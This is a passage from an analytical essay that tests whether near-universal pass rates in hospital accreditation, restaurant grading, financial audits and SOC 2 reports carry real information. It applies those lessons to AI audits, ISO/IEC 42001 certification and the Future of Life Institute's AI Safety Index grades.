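| US surgery center accreditation | Fiscal 2021 | 872 surveys | 91% | CMS |
| A grade for San Diego restaurants | Study from 2012 | | Nearly all | Daniel Ho |
| Clean audit opinion for US listed companies | | | Nearly all | |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | | | | |
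| SOC 2 security report | | | | |

The two percentages are the shares of surveys that didn't end in a denial. Another 69 hospitals withdrew from accreditation in the same year. Some probably closed or changed accreditors, but even if all of them left to avoid failing, the hospital rate would still be about 93%.

Nearly all listed companies have clean audit opinions because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally won't accept accounts with a qualified or adverse one. ISO's yearly survey counts valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificates but not the applicants that certifiers refused or that gave up. It therefore doesn't give a pass rate, and a customer who looks at Anthropic's certificate can't tell from the survey whether it was hard to get. A SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines how a company protects its customers' data, has no pass mark, although many customers treat having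 a report as a pass.

### Why an honest program might refuse almost nobody

Applicants can read the requirements in advance, perhaps pay for a trial audit, and postpone the real one if they aren't ready. They can also fix what the auditor finds before the verdict. A refusal therefore mostly means that someone misjudged when the company was ready, and a program with many refusals would waste applicants' and auditors' time.

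This is a good defense of high pass rates, and it can be tested. If companies fix their faults before the verdict, an independent team that visits soon afterwards should find few serious faults. The certified organizations should also do better than they did before, or better than similar organizations that nobody checked.

### Hospitals two months after accreditation

CMS used to run almost exactly this test. State inspectors surveyed a representative sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor had found. The fiscal 2020 figures end in March because of the pandemic.

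| | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that state inspectors surveyed again | 99 | 40 |
| Hospitals where they found a serious deficiency | 48 | 19 |
| Hospitals where the accreditor had missed at least one of these | 42 | 18 |

A deficiency counts as serious here if the hospital fails a whole federal condition, such as the one on patients' rights, rather than just one aspect of it. State inspectors found at least one serious deficiency in 67 of the hospitals, nearly half, and the accreditor had missed something in 60 of those.

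The 60 may overstate the accreditors' failures. Some of the problems may have started after the accreditor left. CMS also gives no partial credit, so an accreditor that found four of five serious deficiencies still counts as having missed one. And many of the misses concerned the building, including fire safety, which an accreditor could overlook while judging the medical care well. But about a quarter of the re-surveyed hospitals had a missed deficiency in health and safety, so building problems don't explain all the misses. If the defense of high pass rates were right, we would expect far fewer serious faults two months after a visit.

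The accreditor's severity grades also affect the number of denials, because a single serious deficiency on a hospital's first survey means automatic denial. CMS found that accreditors had graded some deficiencies lower than their own surveyors' notes supported, and warned that this may create a "false low" in the number of denials. The re-surveys wouldn't reveal this, because CMS counts a problem as found even if the accreditor gave it the lower grade.

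An accreditor that denies more hospitals is not necessarily more thorough. In fiscal 2021, the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, denied four hospitals in 913 surveys (0.4%), while its competitor DNV denied 13 in 167 (7.8%). Some of the gap arose because first surveys, where the automatic rule applies, made up a much larger share of DNV's surveys. In the re-surveys of 2019 and 2020, DNV had missed a serious deficiency at nine of 16 hospitals and the Joint Commission at 47 of 114. Sixteen hospitals are too few to show that DNV was worse, but there is no sign that its lower pass rate came with better detection.

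### Whether accreditation helps patients

Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in the medical journal *The BMJ*, compared patients at 3,337 accredited hospitals with patients at 1,063 hospitals that state inspectors had reviewed instead. The study covered about 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over between 2014 and 2017. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, gives the main results:

| | Accredited | State-reviewed |
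|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Died within 30 days, surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmitted, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmitted, surgical conditions | 15.9% | 15.6% |

The differences are small and don't all favor accreditation. Lam and colleagues also found no evidence that hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did better than those accredited by other organizations.

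State inspectors had examined the hospitals in the second column against the same federal conditions, so this study compares two kinds of inspection. It can't show what would happen to patients if nobody inspected hospitals, so people who sometimes cite it as proof that accreditation is useless go too far. The result is still a problem for the private accreditors, who presumably want hospitals to believe that their certificate means more than the state's review.

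Supporters of accreditation reply that most research is favorable. Pellegrini (2019), in a column for the American College of Surgeons, reports that of 170 published articles with a statistical analysis, 135 favored accreditation or certification, 22 were neutral, nine were mixed and four were negative. He also argues, fairly, that studies should measure the outcomes that accreditation is meant to improve. But counting articles gives a weak comparison of hospitals the same weight as a strong one, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect. Hospitals that seek accreditation may also have been better run to begin with.

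Unannounced hospital surveys provide evidence about preparation. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during a survey with patients admitted in the weeks before and after. The death rate within 30 days was roughly 0.1 percentage points lower, after adjustment, for patients admitted during a survey, and then went back up. So staff do something differently when surveyors arrive, and it seems to help patients slightly, but the improvement doesn't last, as the defense needs it to.

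In June, CMS (2026) announced a final rule that addresses several of these problems. It limits the consulting that accreditors sell to the facilities they accredit, often just before a survey. This advice might lead a hospital to fix real problems or just teach it what to say. The rule also bars accreditors' staff from surveying facilities where they or their close relatives have an interest. CMS had found that some accreditors broke its policy by telling facilities when surveyors were coming, and that some facilities kept their accreditation after Medicare had expelled them over quality and safety.

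The same rule sets up a new check in which observers watch the accreditor's surveyors at work. This may help train surveyors, but it is a worse test of what they miss, because people tend to be more careful when they know somebody is watching. In the pilot, no second team inspected the hospital, and the last such inspections were in 2019 and 2020. The rule, as listed in the Federal Register, keeps an "outcome" disparity rate alongside a "process" one, so CMS may still compare results in some form.

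### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles, San Diego and New York

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post a hygiene grade where customers could see it. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers started to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. For years this was the standard example of a simple public grade that worked.

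Daniel Ho's later study of ten jurisdictions was much less encouraging. In San Diego, almost every restaurant had an A. In New York the grades varied more, but a good score at one inspection hardly predicted a good score at the next. Ho found no discernible drop in foodborne illness after New York introduced letter grades in 2010.

The two studies partly address different questions. Jin and Leslie compared the same county before and after grading, so they could detect an improvement even if every restaurant ended up with an A. Ho asked whether customers can learn anything from a grade about how one restaurant compares with another. Both could be right, because grading might have made restaurants cleaner across a whole city and still left them all with the same grade.

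San Diego's results therefore don't refute the defense of high pass rates, because restaurants there might have been clean. The evidence from New York is harder to reconcile with that defense. If a score reflects how a kitchen is run, it should help predict the next one, but Ho found the scoring there rather random. New York also reinspects a restaurant that misses an A before settling its grade. This gives the owner a chance to fix problems, as the defense recommends, but it also gives the restaurant a second chance to get a better score by luck. Ho found that settling disputes over grades took inspections away from places with greater health hazards. There are very few AI auditors, and they could likewise be diverted from more serious risks if developers contest every middling grade.

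The most important part of the Los Angeles result, that grading reduced illness, has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader repeated the analysis with better hospital data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before Los Angeles introduced grading, and that illness fell when the outbreak ended. They also found the same "effect" in other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading.

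The remaining findings are higher scores and more attentive customers. The scores could have risen because kitchens got cleaner, or because inspectors became more lenient, knowing that each point could now lose a restaurant customers. Without the illness result, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. An AI audit program could easily produce the same pattern, with grades that improve every year and no independent measure to compare them with.

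### Clean audit opinions and the inspectors behind them

Financial audits fit the defense better than hospitals do, at least until the auditor signs. Companies routinely correct their draft accounts when the auditor objects, and they have to, because the SEC won't accept a bad opinion. If auditors were excellent, almost all their opinions would be clean.

Unfortunately, auditors who signed without looking would produce the same result. To tell the two cases apart, PCAOB, the US audit regulator described earlier, inspects a selection of audits after they are finished. Its most serious type of finding, listed in Part I.A of its reports, is that the auditor didn't have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. The accounts may still have been right, but the auditor couldn't properly have known that, and investors thought it did.

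| Inspection year | Big Four audits with such a finding | All inspected firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 39% |
| 2025 | 8% | |

The figures up to 2022 come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025), and the all-firm rates for 2023 and 2024 come from the PCAOB. The 2025 rate comes from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). The Journal of Accountancy, a trade magazine, also reports a significant decrease in the PCAOB's wider data for 2025.

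The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, did much worse than the Big Four in 2025, when inspectors found such deficiencies in 34% of the BDO audits they reviewed and 33% of Grant Thornton's. BDO's rate had been 86% two years earlier. Auditors of brokerage firms did worse still, with inspectors faulting 66% of the audits they reviewed in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

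These percentages cover only the audits that PCAOB inspected. It chooses most of those because they look risky, so the typical audit is probably better. But inspectors review only portions of each audit and can miss problems in the rest. The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the profession, accepts the findings as useful information in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) but says they aren't a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

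Even after these allowances, inspectors have repeatedly found that auditors signed clean opinions without enough evidence, which companies can't cause by preparing well.

### The sudden improvement of 2025

The fall from 20% to 8% in a single year raises the same problem for the auditors themselves, because nearly all of them now pass. EY's rate dropped from 28% to 5%, which EY told Ho and Flook was the direct result of a $1 billion investment in technology and people.

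George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that this is the full explanation. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the chance that random variation explains EY's improvement at 1 in 6,000. A calculation like this actually gives the chance of so large a drop if EY's true rate had stayed the same, but luck is a poor explanation either way. Something changed, whether the audits, the choice of which audits to inspect, or the inspectors.

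Kramer suspects the inspectors' superiors. Since 2025 the SEC has replaced nearly all of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to shrink its staff. Firms see their draft reports and can ask the board to remove findings. The year before, all four final reports had the same date. This time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July, which would make sense if some firms had contested their findings and the board had taken time to consider their objections. The board's chair and his chief of staff used to work at EY. Kramer doesn't know whether they took part, and says his explanation piles speculation on speculation.

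He also measures the improvement against the trend since 2022, which is a convenient starting point because the Big Four's rate was only 12% in 2020, and Deloitte's was 4%. Over six years, 2022 to 2024 might be the unusual period. The published rates would look the same whether the auditors got worse and then better or the inspectors got stricter and then more lenient.

Results from elsewhere give the doubters some support. Audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions found at least one deficiency in 35% of the audits they inspected, up from 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey*. The survey covers firms affiliated with the six largest global networks, which include some of the brands that improved so quickly in the United States. But national firms in a network are separate businesses with their own staff, and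 regulators don't all inspect the same way, so both trends could be real.

Drafts of inspection reports are confidential by law, so outsiders can't check how many findings were dropped from the final versions. Kramer suggests that the audit committees of client companies ask their auditors for the drafts, which the auditors are allowed to share. An AI regulator could avoid this argument by publishing how many findings its inspectors proposed and how many stayed in the final reports.

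### Critical audit matters

Regulators have also tried to make clean opinions more informative. Since 2019, auditors of the largest US companies have had to describe "critical audit matters", the parts of the audit that involved especially difficult or subjective judgment. Britain introduced a similar requirement several years earlier.

Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson, in *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?*, studied the British reports and found no evidence that the new sections gave investors any information they didn't already have. Companies had already disclosed most of the risks in earlier reports and announcements.

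In a critical audit matter, the auditor describes where the work was difficult but usually not what they found there, and the final opinion stays just as clean. An AI auditor could similarly write that testing for cyberattack skills requires careful judgment, but any reader of the developer's safety framework could have guessed that. Readers would learn something new if the auditor reported that one required test didn't run before 3 March.

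The requirement may have helped in another way. Burke, Hoitash and colleagues, in *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters*, found that managers revised the notes to the accounts that these sections referred to. Managers presumably took more care over a note once they knew the auditor would point readers to it. The defense of high pass rates also applies here, on a small scale, and in this case there is evidence for it.

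### Security reports that look alike

AI companies and other software suppliers often need a SOC 2 report before a large customer will sign a contract. Dozens of vendors sell tools that automatically collect the evidence for the report, and some promise results in weeks or hours. Most vendors can't issue the report themselves, so they send clients to accounting firms, often small ones.

In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, a member of the accounting profession's working group on SOC reports describes comparing five reports from the same source and finding them identical apart from the client's logo. Other members worry about a few accountants signing very large numbers of reports, or simply taking the client's word. Their firms compete with the cheap providers, so they have an interest in the complaint. The vendors answer that their tools make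 a useful examination affordable to more companies, which is probably also true.

The best-known case concerns Delve, a San Francisco startup that automates this kind of work. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused it of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without checking (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). Delve disputes this and, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, attributes the similarity between reports to standard industry templates. One of its founders said that Delve has since parted ways with the startup accelerator Y Combinator, according to Economic Times reporting reposted by Infinity Compliance. That doesn't settle whether the accusations are true, because an accelerator can end a relationship for many reasons.

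Delve's explanation could be right about part of a report, since two companies that use the same cloud provider may well have the same controls and describe them in the same words. Templates are a much less plausible explanation if the reports also give the same test results for different companies or describe meetings that never happened. A second accountant could resolve most of this by checking the original records for 20 randomly chosen clients.

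Sometimes the problem is on the client's side. WSGR's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor* (2026) reports that in December 2025 US prosecutors indicted a former senior manager at a government contractor over alleged misrepresentations about its cybersecurity compliance. A client can deceive an honest auditor, but an auditor who never checks can approve a client without being deceived. Customers holding the report can't tell whether the auditor was deceived, never checked, or did weeks of proper work.

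This evidence doesn't show what share of SOC 2 reports are bad. But the defense of high pass rates depends on applicants expecting a real examination, and a company that buys a report because it is quick and painless doesn't expect one. The profession has started to respond. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance for accountants who review other firms' work, and the AICPA is considering a quality badge for participating firms. The badge would also need evidence that firms can fail to qualify for it.

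ISO/IEC 42001 certificates may not have the same weakness, because certifiers answer to accreditation bodies, as in the RvA complaint described earlier. Still, the commercial pressure is similar. An AI company that wants a certificate to satisfy a customer, and doesn't care what the audit finds, has a strong incentive to choose the fastest certifier.

### The AI Safety Index, where nobody gets a B

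Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies without an application process, and they can't withdraw. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects public evidence and sends the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then grade each company in six areas, including risk assessment and governance matters such as whistleblowing. The Summer 2026 edition uses 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June.

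| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 | Previous grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | | No |

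Grades spread like this can carry up to about 2.2 bits of information per company by the formula in the previous section, compared with 0.14 for a certificate with a 98% pass rate. This is only an upper limit, and grades assigned at random could have the same one.

Low marks don't prove that grading is accurate any more than high marks do, and there are reasons to be careful with these. The five companies that answered the survey are also the five that ranked highest. This may be because careful companies are more likely to answer surveys, but answering also gives the experts more to reward, and taking part is itself one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized, though a company could disagree with that statement and still run every safety test it promised.

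The letter grades also look more precise than they are. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because it scored 0.02 points below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The experts choose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute publishes only the average of their grades. Readers can't tell whether all seven gave OpenAI something close to a C or some gave it a B and others a D. The institute could publish the spread without saying who gave which grade.

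The biggest limit is that the experts can't read a company's internal records. The imaginary developer's skipped test would have affected its grade only if somebody had leaked the fact or the company had admitted it.

However, the Index can detect weakened commitments that an auditor with full access would miss. It criticizes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Dropping a pledge lowers a company's score on the Index, but makes the company slightly more likely to pass an audit against its own framework.
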